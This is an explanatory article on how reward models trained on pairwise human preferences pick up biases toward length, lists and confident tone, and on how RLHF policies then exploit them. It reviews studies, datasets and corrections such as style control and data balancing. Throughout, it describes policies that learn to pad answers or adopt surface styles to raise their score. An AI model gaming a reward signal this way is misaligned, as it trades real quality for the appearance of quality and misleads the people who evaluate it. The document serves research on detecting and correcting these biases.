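# Length and style biases in reward models trained on pairwise preferences

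## How a reward model is trained from pairwise choices

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score. Developers of chat assistants train it on records of people choosing between two answers to the same prompt, so that the chosen answer tends to score higher. They then fine-tune the assistant to produce answers that score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it because almost anyone can choose between two answers to an open-ended question, even though nobody can write a formula for a good one.

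During fine-tuning, the reward model's score replaces the human judge. If the score rises with an answer's length, bullet points or confident tone, the assistant will learn to produce more of these whether or not its answers improve. How strongly real reward models have this fault, and whether models built from features that people choose have less of it, depends on how the fitting works and on how little information a pairwise choice contains.

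### From a prompt to a preference pair

Training starts with a language model that has only learned to continue text. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 405B is prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gives the right name, then continues with text about an executive order, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers first fine-tune such a model on example questions and answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model answers the question and then stops.

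Next they collect preferences. Someone writes a prompt, one or two models produce two responses, and a judge picks one. The two responses and a label marking the winner make up a preference pair. The judge may be a paid annotator, an expert, another language model or an automatic checker. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, points out that the choice of judge determines which distinctions the reward model can learn.

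*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used three datasets whose preference labels were produced in different ways. In WebGPT, which has about 19,600 examples, human annotators compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, the winner of two answers to a technical question is the one with more StackExchange upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote the losing answer under an instruction such as to be unhelpful, so the label came from the instruction and nobody compared the answers.

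In some interfaces, judges also rate how strongly they prefer an answer. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other, but Lambert notes that the developers still reduced these ratings to a binary signal before training. The preferred answer is not necessarily correct, since both answers may be wrong and the label then marks the less bad one.

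### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

To turn labels into scores, developers need a rule that connects the two. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. For a prompt x and responses A and B, it sets

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model gives A a 69% chance of being chosen over B. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%.

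Fitting means adjusting the network until the labels in the data become as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)),

and training lowers its average over all pairs. In the example, if the judge did pick A, the loss is about 0.37. If the judge picked B, it is about 1.17, and the resulting push on the scores is more than twice as strong, since the size of the push equals the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome (0.69 against 0.31). This is ordinary logistic regression, with a difference of scores as its input.

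The formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a given prompt changes no probability, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself, and the loss does nothing to make scores comparable across prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on pairs held out of training, its calibration and its downstream results, and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of worth.

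The model also rests on assumptions about people. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), a single number captures them, only the difference in that number affects the odds that one response is preferred to another, and judgements are independent, with no differences between annotators. Real judgements often violate these assumptions.

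So what does the fit recover when the assumptions fail? Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked this out. Training finds the Bradley–Terry model whose choice probabilities lie closest to the real ones, and it gives most weight to the kinds of pair that the data contain most often. They also identified a case where the model fits exactly, namely when the process that produces the data draws winners and losers independently of each other for each prompt. The score then has a simple form:

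r(x, y) = log [ p⁺(y | x) / p⁻(y | x) ],

where p⁺ is the probability of drawing response y as a winner and p⁻ the probability of drawing it as a loser. A response scores high, in other words, when it resembles past winners more than past losers. Nothing in this ratio separates the property that earned the wins from a property that merely came along with it.

### Learned features and hand-engineered features

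The Bradley–Terry model leaves open how the network computes r, and developers have two broad designs to choose from.

The usual one starts from a language model. The network reads the prompt and the response together and forms an internal representation of them, a long vector h(x, y), at the last token. A final linear layer multiplies each entry of that vector by a weight and adds up the results:

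r = w·h(x, y).

*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) gives the design in this form. Training adjusts the weights w and normally much of the network underneath, so the entries of the vector h are features learned to reduce the loss. Nobody specified what any entry should stand for, and one that tracks length can reduce the loss just as one that tracks accuracy can, provided it helps predict the labels.

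The alternative keeps the weighted sum and replaces the vector with a list that people wrote:

r = λ·f(x, y).

Each entry of f is a hand-engineered feature. Code can count some of them, such as the number of words or bullet points. For others, developers prompt a language model to rate the response, for instance on readability. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) built such reward models in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*. They chose 13 features, including helpfulness, factuality, readability, "biased" and "too-long", wrote a prompt for each, and used either GPT-3.5 or a smaller open model, Flan-T5-XL, to rate the responses. They added response length as a fourteenth feature because it helped on one of their two datasets. After putting all the features on a common scale, they took the difference between the two responses in each pair and fitted a logistic regression to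 predict the winner. The resulting model has 14 coefficients, and a person can read all of them. For comparison, they trained a standard reward model with a linear head on Flan-T5-XL, which has 3 billion parameters.

The two designs therefore share a loss and the last step of the calculation, but differ in what determines the vector's contents. With hand-engineered features, a property missing from the list cannot directly affect the score, and any direct reward for length appears as a coefficient that developers can inspect or delete. Length can still affect the score indirectly. A language model that rates "helpfulness" may give higher ratings to longer answers, in which case the coefficient on helpfulness will partly reward length.

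Researchers also use the second equation to study preference data without training an assistant. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used GPT-4 to compare the responses in each pair on 24 features, then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature, such as assertiveness, raised a response's chance of being preferred when the other features were equal. These estimates are less reliable when features overlap. Two of the 24 features were explicit and implicit agreement with the user, and their effects were hard to separate.

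Some designs fall in between. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) describes reward models that take a weighted sum of learned scores for several named aspects of a response. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) instead adds structured features to a reward model that takes the text as input.

### How preferences reach the assistant

Once the reward model exists, developers can train against it. The language model under training is the policy. In the classic recipe, proximal policy optimization (PPO), the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable, in small steps. A policy left free to chase the score may end up producing strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for straying from the model they started with. The quantity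 to maximise becomes

average score − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Lambert derives the exact policy that maximises this quantity. It multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β), then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. If the starting model gives two responses equally often and their scores differ by 0.8, then at β = 0.2 the ideal policy gives the higher-scoring one about 55 times as often as the other. Actual training only approaches this policy, but the formula shows how a modest bias in the score can grow into a large one in behaviour. Singhal and colleagues observed that answers do tend to lengthen after RLHF.

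Best-of-n requires no further training. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Researchers like it as a low-compute substitute for reinforcement learning, since a larger n optimizes more strongly for the score. Go and colleagues used up to 256 responses per prompt. If developers fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring responses, the method becomes rejection sampling.

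Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss but replaces r(x, y) with β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), where π(y | x) and π₀(y | x) are the probabilities that the policy and the starting model assign to the response. Training increases this quantity for preferred responses relative to rejected ones. Because the policy's own probabilities define the reward, developers have no separate score to inspect or correct. Any patterns in the labels, including stylistic ones, affect the assistant directly.

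### What a label leaves out

Suppose a judge compares two answers to a medical question and prefers the one that corrects a common error, runs to three paragraphs, uses headings and opens with a kind word. The label is a single bit recording which answer the judge preferred, so it is the same whether the judge cared about the correction, the headings or the kindness. Comments from the judge might explain the choice, but the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't use them.

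In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) describe the difficulty in terms of causal inference. The data show which of two responses a judge chose, but not which one the same judge would have chosen if one of them had been shorter. Many pairs together can make up for this if properties such as length and completeness vary independently across them, but often they don't. Complete answers usually need some elaboration, so few are also short, which makes it hard to distinguish a preference for completeness from a preference for length.

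Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how correlation between two qualities in the training data affects a reward model's accuracy, using qualities unrelated to style. UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, rates each response for truthfulness and for following instructions, and the two ratings have a correlation of 0.63 across the full dataset. They generated preference labels from a fixed rule that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters, then trained reward models on subsets with different correlations between the ratings. On new pairs with the same correlation as the training data, accuracy was 69.3% at zero correlation and 67.6% at 0.9. On pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. The usual test on held-out pairs would have missed most of this decline.

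A confound is a property that tends to accompany winning answers but isn't the reason they win. (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar reserve "confounding" for user traits that affect both what users ask and what they like, and call length and formatting "spurious features".) If a judge would still prefer the longer answer when the content was the same, the preference for length is a legitimate taste, and the reward model has learned something true about that judge. Otherwise, length was a confound, and a reward model that favours it has made a mistake. Developers may not want to satisfy even a real taste for length, because a hurried annotator can favour longer answers for reasons they would reject on a second reading.

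Singhal and colleagues allow that length may be a legitimate thing to optimise, since longer answers may be more informative. But that argument supports rewarding information, and length will stop correlating with information once a policy learns to pad. Readers also have real preferences about length, which depend on the task. The same reader may want a terse summary and an expansive short story.

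The test applies equally to format and tone. *RewardExplainer* (2026), a method for explaining why a reward model scored one response above another, uses instructions that make a similar distinction between real improvements, such as better reasoning or relevance, and shortcuts, such as needless length, formatting, prestige language, confidence and validation of the user.

Two answers to a question about the capital of Australia can differ in length. One says only "Canberra", and the other gives Canberra, restates the question and gives Canberra again. For format, Lambert compares a single plain sentence on how to sleep better with a page on the same topic that has headings, numbered steps and bold text. For tone, his example is a user panicking about a presentation. One answer tells the user to stop overthinking it, and the other begins by acknowledging the stress.

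Only the Canberra pair is a fair test. Lambert's formatted answer on sleep contains more advice than the plain one, and his warm reply includes advice, missing from the blunt one, to pick out the one or two points the audience should remember. A judge who preferred the fuller answer in either case might have been choosing it for its content. Isolating the effect of format would require writing the same tips once as a sentence and once as a list. Researchers use the term "counterfactual pair" for two versions of a response that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one property. Ordinary preference data contain very few such pairs.

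## Length, formatting and tone in the preference data

Preference labels can favour long or heavily formatted answers before anyone trains a reward model on them. A simple check is to predict the winner of each pair from one surface property, such as length, and count how often the prediction is right. A property unrelated to the labels would predict the winner correctly 50% of the time.

### Always picking the longer answer

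Singhal and colleagues tried the rule "always pick the longer answer" on their three datasets. It was right on 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of the Stack pairs and 63.1% of the RLCD pairs.

Only the WebGPT figure comes from people who compared the two answers. Someone who upvotes one Stack answer may not have read the other, and RLCD's 63.1% reflects how often a model told to be unhelpful writes the shorter response. The length pattern is strongest in RLCD, where people did not judge the responses. The datasets also differ in other ways, such as average response length (45 tokens, or word pieces, in RLCD, 169 in WebGPT and 236 in Stack), so the labelling method may not explain the whole gap.

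Even an accuracy of 55.7% could noticeably shift a policy toward longer answers. If a reward model's only input were whether an answer was the longer or the shorter of a pair, the Bradley–Terry fit would set the score difference to log(0.557/0.443), about 0.23. With the KL penalty at β = 0.2, the ideal policy would then give the longer of two otherwise equally likely answers about three times as often as the shorter. At RLCD's 63.1%, the difference would be 0.54 and the ratio about 15. These numbers are only an illustration, because real reward models use far more than length.

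The rule also fails when answers get too long. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, plotted crowdworkers' quality ratings against word count. Ratings rose with length up to a point, then fell as answers began to repeat themselves. Past that peak, "pick the longer" selects the lower-rated answer, so the rule's accuracy can understate how much length matters.

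### Lists and jargon

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined formatting and vocabulary in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, which developers have used to train many open reward models. GPT-4o identified which answers were lists and which contained jargon. The list was preferred in 65.5% of pairs where only one answer was a list, and the answer with jargon was preferred in 54.4% of pairs where only one contained it.

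Bharadwaj and colleagues call the labels human, but people may not have chosen all of those winners, because Skywork pools several datasets, including HelpSteer2, OffsetBias and WildGuard. Some prompts will also have asked for a list, and in those cases the list won because it followed the instruction.

The same researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite answers to produce 100 counterfactual pairs for each property. Three paid annotators judged each pair, and the majority decided. The reward models in the study picked the structured version 89.5% of the time, and the annotators picked it about as often. The annotators picked the version with more jargon only 20.9% of the time.

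People liked lists even when the content stayed roughly the same, which suggests that they prefer the format itself, at least for the short, one-sentence questions in this test. Responses with jargon won slightly more than half the time in the training data but lost heavily when jargon was tested in isolation. Jargon is most likely a confound that tends to accompany something else judges want, such as expertise.

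### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a public website where visitors type a prompt, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site ranks the models by these votes. If voters favour long, formatted answers, a developer can raise a model's rank by making it write that way. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced a correction for this called style control.

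The uncorrected ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model with one strength θ for each chatbot, in place of a score for each response:

log-odds that A beats B = θ_A − θ_B.

Style control adds the style of the two answers to the same equation. For every vote, a program measures the length of both answers and counts their headings, bold passages and lists. It takes the difference between the answers on each measure and puts the differences on a common scale. The equation becomes

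log-odds that A beats B = θ_A − θ_B + γ₁·d(length) + γ₂·d(headings) + γ₃·d(bold) + γ₄·d(lists),

where each d is a scaled difference and each γ is a coefficient. The regression estimates the strengths and the coefficients together from all the votes, and the site can then rank models by θ alone. The operators later added two more covariates, for emojis and for sentiment, meaning how positive the wording is.

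A coefficient of 0.25 on length, for example, would mean that between two equally strong models, an answer one unit longer on the common scale wins 56% of the time. The estimate relies on variation in the length of each model's answers. If A beats B more often when A's answer is unusually long for A, the coefficient is higher.

That comparison doesn't hold content fixed. A model may write longer answers to the prompts where it has more useful content to offer, and the regression will then attribute to length some wins that were due to content. When the site removes the length term, it also removes some of the credit for that content. A developer who relies on style-controlled rankings is therefore judging what should count, as well as correcting an error.

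In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect of formatting on votes in Arena, where real users choose between answers to their own questions. With the difference in word count held constant, headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's predicted win rate by 19 percentage points. The two answers differed in this formatting in 45% of the conversations.

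### Confident answers and unnoticed errors

Tone can influence preferences less directly, by changing which errors a judge notices. Hosking and colleagues tested this with five chat models from 2023, including Llama 2 13B, on summarising news, writing product descriptions and answering how-to questions. They used hidden instructions to tell the models to respond either in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or in an authoritative, assertive and persuasive one. A second pair of instructions asked for simple or complex language.

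Separate groups of crowdworkers then judged 1,500 answers. One group rated overall quality from 1 to 5, another marked whether each answer contained various kinds of error, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. Because the instructions might change how many errors the models really made, Hosking and colleagues also checked 300 examples of each error type themselves. These are the shares of answers in which each side found an error, leaving out answers that refused the request:

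| Instruction to the model | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Conflicts with the prompt: crowdworkers | Conflicts with the prompt: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers and the most in the cautious ones, but the researchers found the opposite. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, which may explain why they actually contained fewer errors.

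Complex language had no such effect. The researchers found factual errors in 25.0% of the simply worded answers and 18.6% of the complex ones. The crowdworkers found errors in far fewer answers, but they also found them more often in the simply worded ones (5.1%) than in the complex ones (4.4%).

Crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and they earned £0.60 per pair. Median pay across the experiments was a little over £13 an hour, which implies that they spent under three minutes reading two answers and checking each for several kinds of error. With so little time, they may have been tempted to rely on an answer's confident tone instead of checking it. The researchers' own marks aren't neutral either, because the researchers knew what they were testing, but that alone would not easily explain a gap of 22 points on the assertive answers.

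Errors that people did notice had only a modest effect on overall ratings. In an earlier experiment with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the quality score given by a different group. Refusing to answer lowered the score most. Factual errors and conflicts with the prompt also lowered it, but by much less.

Assertiveness and perceived quality also rose together, with a correlation of 0.68. The correlation doesn't show which causes which. Good answers may sound more assertive, and less assertive answers tended to be shorter. The error-marking results are stronger evidence because the researchers set the tone of those answers.

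Two further findings suggest that the labels depend on how developers collect them. The crowdworkers sometimes saw an answer that belonged to a different prompt, and they marked it down for factual errors as well as irrelevance, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false. A bad first impression apparently affected their other ratings. When people had to check for specific errors before rating quality, their ratings followed those errors more closely. Developers can therefore give accuracy somewhat more weight in the labels by asking about it first.

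### Preferences that change from one dataset to the next

All the tests so far, like the 24-feature regression described earlier, started from properties that researchers had picked in advance. Movva and colleagues built a method that finds the properties in the data. A language model turns each response into a vector that represents its meaning, and the method subtracts one response's vector from the other's. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using only about four for each pair. Another language model describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", based on pairs in which the feature is strong. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how each feature affects a response's chance of winning, controlling for the difference in word count.

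They applied this to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code. Judges consistently preferred direct, relevant answers, and they preferred structured formatting to paragraphs. In Community Alignment, a dataset in which people compared answers to questions about values, writing paragraphs where the other answer used bullet points lowered the predicted win rate by 48 points, while directness raised it by 36.

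Tone was much less consistent. Reddit users, whose upvotes supply the labels in one dataset, favoured slang and informal language by 7 points, and Arena voters also favoured an informal tone. In PRISM, where annotators discussed contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, informality was the most disliked of the properties that Movva and colleagues compared across datasets. Confidence split in a similar way:

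- On Reddit, a definitive, unqualified answer gained 8 points.
- In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early dataset, expressing uncertainty or deflecting cost 14 points.
- In PRISM, asserting a definite opinion cost 8 points, but so did declining to give any view, at 14.

These results suggest that people don't share a single preference for confidence or warmth. PRISM's annotators wanted a model to engage with hard subjects and stay balanced, while Reddit's voters were often looking for encouragement or a joke. Developers routinely mix such datasets to train one reward model. Opposite preferences may then cancel out, or the reward model may apply one community's preferences to conversations where they don't fit.

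People within a single dataset disagree as well. Formatting was by far the most divisive feature in Community Alignment. Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs to lists, despite a strong majority preference for lists. A reward model that gives each response the same score for every user will serve that minority badly, even if it has learned the majority's preference perfectly.

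Movva and colleagues measured how well these features predict human choices using the AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The features reached 0.672 on average and a fine-tuned reward model reached 0.766, so about four features per pair achieved roughly two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. Many of the features concern content, such as refusing a request or recommending eco-friendly options, so this result does not mean that style accounts for two thirds of human choice. The vectors also capture factual correctness poorly, and the questions where it matters most had already been removed.

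The way developers generate the two answers also matters, because judges can only express a preference about something that differs between the answers. PRISM sampled from 21 different models, and the answers often differed in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers reflecting diverse values, and these differed more in subject matter. Bullet points still had a large effect in Community Alignment, so a strong formatting preference can appear even when style is fairly uniform. Developers can, however, check for such differences before paying for labels.

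### Do people want length, or what comes with it?

One reason to prefer a longer answer is that it may contain more information. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) split the quality that a judge perceives into desirability and information mass, and assumed that perceived quality is the sum of the two. Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the response given the prompt. They measured it as conditional entropy, which is roughly how much varied content the response adds to the prompt.

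Their main experiments had GPT-4 judge its ordinary answers to 805 prompts against answers it had written under special instructions. Repeating an answer three times left the information mass unchanged, and the repeated answer won less than half the time, so length alone didn't raise the win rate. Asking for a detailed answer raised both the information mass and the win rate, while asking for a concise one lowered both.

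This only partly supports the defence. Information mass rises steadily with word count, so the experiments can't fully separate the two, and a marginal, unrequested detail may raise it as much as a useful one. A request for detail may also improve an answer in other ways. The judge was also a language model, and its preferences can differ from people's. GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 500 words to a question about whether a tweet was offensive, while people preferred a shorter one.

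Hu and colleagues also ran a smaller study in which people compared three kinds of GPT-4 answer with a standard reference answer, then with a reference of similar length. The last column of the table gives GPT-4's verdicts under length control, a statistical correction used by the AlpacaEval benchmark. Like style control, it fits a regression and removes the length term.

| Answers written to be | Chosen by people, standard reference | Chosen by people, reference of similar length | GPT-4's verdicts, length-controlled |
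|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 29.6% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 58.9% | 49.4% |

In each row, using a reference of similar length moved the result a little under halfway back towards 50%. People still preferred the fuller answers and disliked the concise ones. This suggests that length, or whatever comes with it, accounts for a substantial part of the choice, and that other qualities account for another part. The results don't establish that length explains half of the preference, because the match was loose (references came in bands 200 words wide) and the references themselves changed along with their length.

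Hu and colleagues took the last column as evidence against length control because its figures are far from what people chose when they saw the standard reference. That seems unfair to the method, which is meant to estimate what would happen if lengths were equal. The last column is within 6 points of the middle column on the first two rows. On the third it is more than 9 points lower, which may mean that the regression removed credit the answers had earned for being relevant and logical, the same risk described above for style control.

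The most direct evidence on padding comes from Bharadwaj and colleagues, who told GPT-4o to make answers longer and change nothing else. People preferred the longer version only 33.7% of the time. Some of that dislike may be for clumsy prose. In one example, GPT-4o rewrote a plain sentence saying that exercise strengthens muscles to include "muscular fortification through resistance training". Still, the result contrasts with ordinary data, where longer answers win more often than not. One would expect this contrast if people mostly choose answers for their content and the content they prefer tends to be longer.

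The annotators in that test, though, had to justify each choice in writing and could judge no more than three pairs. People who label training data in bulk may read less carefully, and Hosking's crowdworkers show how easily less careful readers can judge a response by its style instead of its content.

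## How a learned reward model picks up length and style

Developers train reward models on ordinary preference data, in which longer responses tend to be better. Whether a model learns to score responses higher just for being longer depends partly on how training adjusts its weights and partly on how well the network can detect the qualities the judges wanted.

### One step of training

Take a reward model with the linear head r = w·h(x, y), and write Δh for the winner's representation minus the loser's. The score difference is d = w·Δh. One step of gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry loss for this pair, with step size η, changes the weights by

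change in w = η · (1 − σ(d)) · Δh.

The factor 1 − σ(d) is the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome, and the vector Δh sets the direction of the weight update. If one entry of Δh tracks the difference in length, training on a pair raises that entry's weight when the winner is longer and lowers it when the winner is shorter.

Training averages these changes over many pairs. If all the weights start at zero, σ(d) is ½ for every pair, and the first step moves each weight in proportion to the average difference between winners and losers on that entry. A cue that favours the winner in many pairs therefore gains weight faster than one that matters in only a few, even if the rarer cue always favours the winner in those few.

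Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of pairs, and quality depends on 100 separate facts. Each fact decides 1% of the pairs, and the answer with the right fact always wins. Length counts as +1 when the winner is longer and −1 when it is shorter. Each fact counts as +1 in the pairs it decides and 0 elsewhere. The average is 0.2 for length and 0.01 for each fact, so with η = 1 the first step gives length a weight of 0.1 and each fact a weight of 0.005. The model now scores the longer answer higher every time and is right in 60% of pairs, although the facts alone would have made it right in all of them. It takes roughly 80 such steps for the weight on each fact to overtake the weight on length.

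Real networks don't keep a separate weight for every fact. If pretraining has already given the network one general representation of "correct", that representation also provides a consistent signal across pairs, and the reward model can learn to use it as fast as it learns to use length. So the argument applies most strongly to qualities that the network represents poorly. Many developers also use optimizers such as Adam, which take relatively larger steps on weights with small gradients, and this would narrow the difference in learning speed. But training is short, which may leave little time to learn the slower cues. Singhal and colleagues stopped when accuracy on held-out pairs stopped rising, usually after one or two passes over the data.

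The size of each step also depends on how far apart the two representations are. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, showed that the update to the whole network is at most proportional to the prediction error times this distance, if the representation changes smoothly with the network's parameters. Two solutions that differ only in one fatal error have similar representations, so training on them barely changes the weights even when the model ranks them wrongly. Among pairs with nearly equal prediction errors, Xie and colleagues found that the gradient still grew with distance. In RewardBench, a standard collection of test pairs, the reasoning pairs had the closest representations and the smallest gradients.

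Xie and colleagues then rescaled each pair's loss to offset the effect of the distance between its two responses. Accuracy on the reasoning pairs rose by 3 to 8 percentage points in all four combinations of base model and dataset, so the weak updates had been limiting the models' accuracy. Xie and colleagues didn't measure length or formatting. But a bulleted list and a paragraph are probably further apart than a right and a wrong calculation in the same layout, in which case differences in layout would get larger updates.

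A training step on one pair also changes the scores of other responses. If the representations stay fixed, the score of a response z changes by η · (1 − σ(d)) · Δh·h(z), so the score rises for any response that resembles the winner more than the loser. Training on a pair in which a long answer about tax wins can therefore raise the scores of long answers about gardening.

DPO trains no separate reward model, but it seems, if anything, more prone to rely on surface wording. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared standard reward models with the implicit ones that DPO builds from the policy's own probabilities. They found that when training changes a standard model's score for one response, the effect on its scores for other responses depends mainly on the model's hidden representations. In an implicit model, the effect depends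 more on the particular tokens in the responses. They trained both kinds on UltraFeedback, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The standard models usually ranked responses more accurately when the test responses had been paraphrased or translated, but the implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code. The experiment tested changes of wording and language, so the results may differ for length and layout.

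Some developers make DPO pairs cheaply by taking every preferred response from one model and every rejected response from another. Any consistent difference between the two models' outputs then favors the same side in nearly every pair. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examined such data and found that length was an easy shortcut for training when the two models came from the Qwen or Gemma families. Length was not an easy shortcut for pairs of OLMo 2 models, but bold text and heading marks still distinguished their outputs on grade-school mathematics problems. Performance after DPO was disappointing on some of these data too, and the paper suggests that style was the shortcut. The evidence is circumstantial because it shows that style distinguishes the two models, but not that removing the stylistic differences would fix the training.

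### When length predicts the winner without causing the win

The gradient argument concerns what a model learns first. Two small calculations with invented numbers illustrate how length can keep its weight even after training is complete.

If every pair contains one long and one short answer, the long one wins 60% of the time, and the model has no other information, the Bradley–Terry fit gives length a weight of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. Since σ(0.405) = 0.6, the model predicts the win rate exactly. But best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it always ranks the long answer above the short one, even though judges preferred the short one 40% of the time. A real model also uses other cues, so a small weight on length would mostly affect the ranking when the answers otherwise score about the same.

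The second calculation lets the model see quality, but imperfectly. Let q be the difference in quality between two answers and L the difference in length, each with variance 1, and let their correlation be 0.5. The labels depend only on q. The model has a noisy reading of quality, m = q + noise, where the noise also has variance 1 and is unrelated to everything else. The best linear prediction of q is then

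0.43·m + 0.29·L.

The weight on length is two thirds of the weight on the quality reading, although length has no effect on the labels. Length gets this weight because it carries information about q that is not in the noisy reading. If the quantities are normally distributed, fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the labels changes the size of both weights but not their ratio.

The weight on length depends on how noisy the reading is:

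| Variance of the noise | Weight on the quality reading | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

Collecting more pairs of the same kind will not change these weights, because they are already the best available for predicting q. The model would rely less on length if it judged quality better, or if length and quality were less correlated in its training pairs.

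Using length also improves a reward model's results on ordinary accuracy tests. If the better answer always wins, the quality reading alone picks the winner in 75% of pairs, and the combined score does so in 77%. If a policy then learns to vary length independently of quality, the combined score's accuracy falls to 72%, while the quality reading's stays at 75%. A developer who chose between the two scores by their accuracy on held-out pairs would choose the combined score, which handles padding worse.

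Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, described the same problem with a causal diagram in which length is a confounder, linked both to the features judges care about and to the learned score. They warned that a reward model with this problem can be nearly perfect on held-out data and still fail once a policy trains against it, because the held-out pairs share the correlation. When they scored 4,000 responses with a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the scores rose strongly with length.

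### Confidence follows length

Singhal and colleagues measured how closely scores follow response length in 2023 reward models built on Llama-7B. For each prompt, they sampled eight responses and calculated the correlation between length and score within the eight. The correlation averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

The longer answer wins only 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs, but the correlation of 0.72 between length and score means that length could account for about half of the variation in scores. A weak tendency in the labels became a strong one in the scores, as in the 60% illustration. The correlation alone doesn't show that length caused the higher scores, since the longer responses may also have been better.

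To find out how the pattern arises, Singhal and colleagues recorded the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score for individual pairs after each of five training passes. They left out the first pass as too noisy and called the average of the rest the model's confidence on that pair. A large positive value means the model ranked the pair correctly by a wide margin, and a large negative value means it ranked the pair wrongly by a wide margin.

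Confidence stayed near zero for most pairs, so the models had learned little about them. Singhal and colleagues then sorted the pairs from confidently wrong to confidently right and found that the share in which the longer answer was preferred rose steadily. The longer answer was usually the preferred one in pairs the models got confidently right, and in most pairs they got confidently wrong, they had favoured the longer answer over the preferred shorter one. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT.

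They suggest that a small set of "easy" pairs, in which the longer answer wins, has a disproportionate effect on training. The plot doesn't establish this, because any model that scored mostly by length would produce the same plot, whichever pairs it had learned that from. The update formula also gives a pair at zero confidence half of the maximum error term, so the thousands of unlearned pairs still contributed to the weight updates. Their contributions may have cancelled out, or been small because the two answers in each pair had similar representations.

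The easy pairs do not seem to be the only source of the length bias. Singhal and colleagues trained new reward models on about half of each dataset, keeping pairs with low confidence. The length correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD. Accuracy fell on all three datasets, by more than 10 points on Stack. On WebGPT at least, the model still learned to favour length from low-confidence pairs alone.

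The direction of the correlation between response length and reward depends on the preference labels, because the Bradley–Terry loss does not itself favour long answers. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, the correlation was about −0.3. Refusals are short and often harmless, so short responses tended to score higher.

### Removing the length signal from the data

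If reward models learn a length bias from the labels, balancing the data so that length doesn't predict the preferred response should prevent it. Singhal and colleagues balanced their data by grouping pairs by the difference in length, in steps of 10 tokens. For example, if the winner was 20 tokens longer in more pairs than it was 20 tokens shorter, they dropped pairs at random from the larger group until the two groups were equal.

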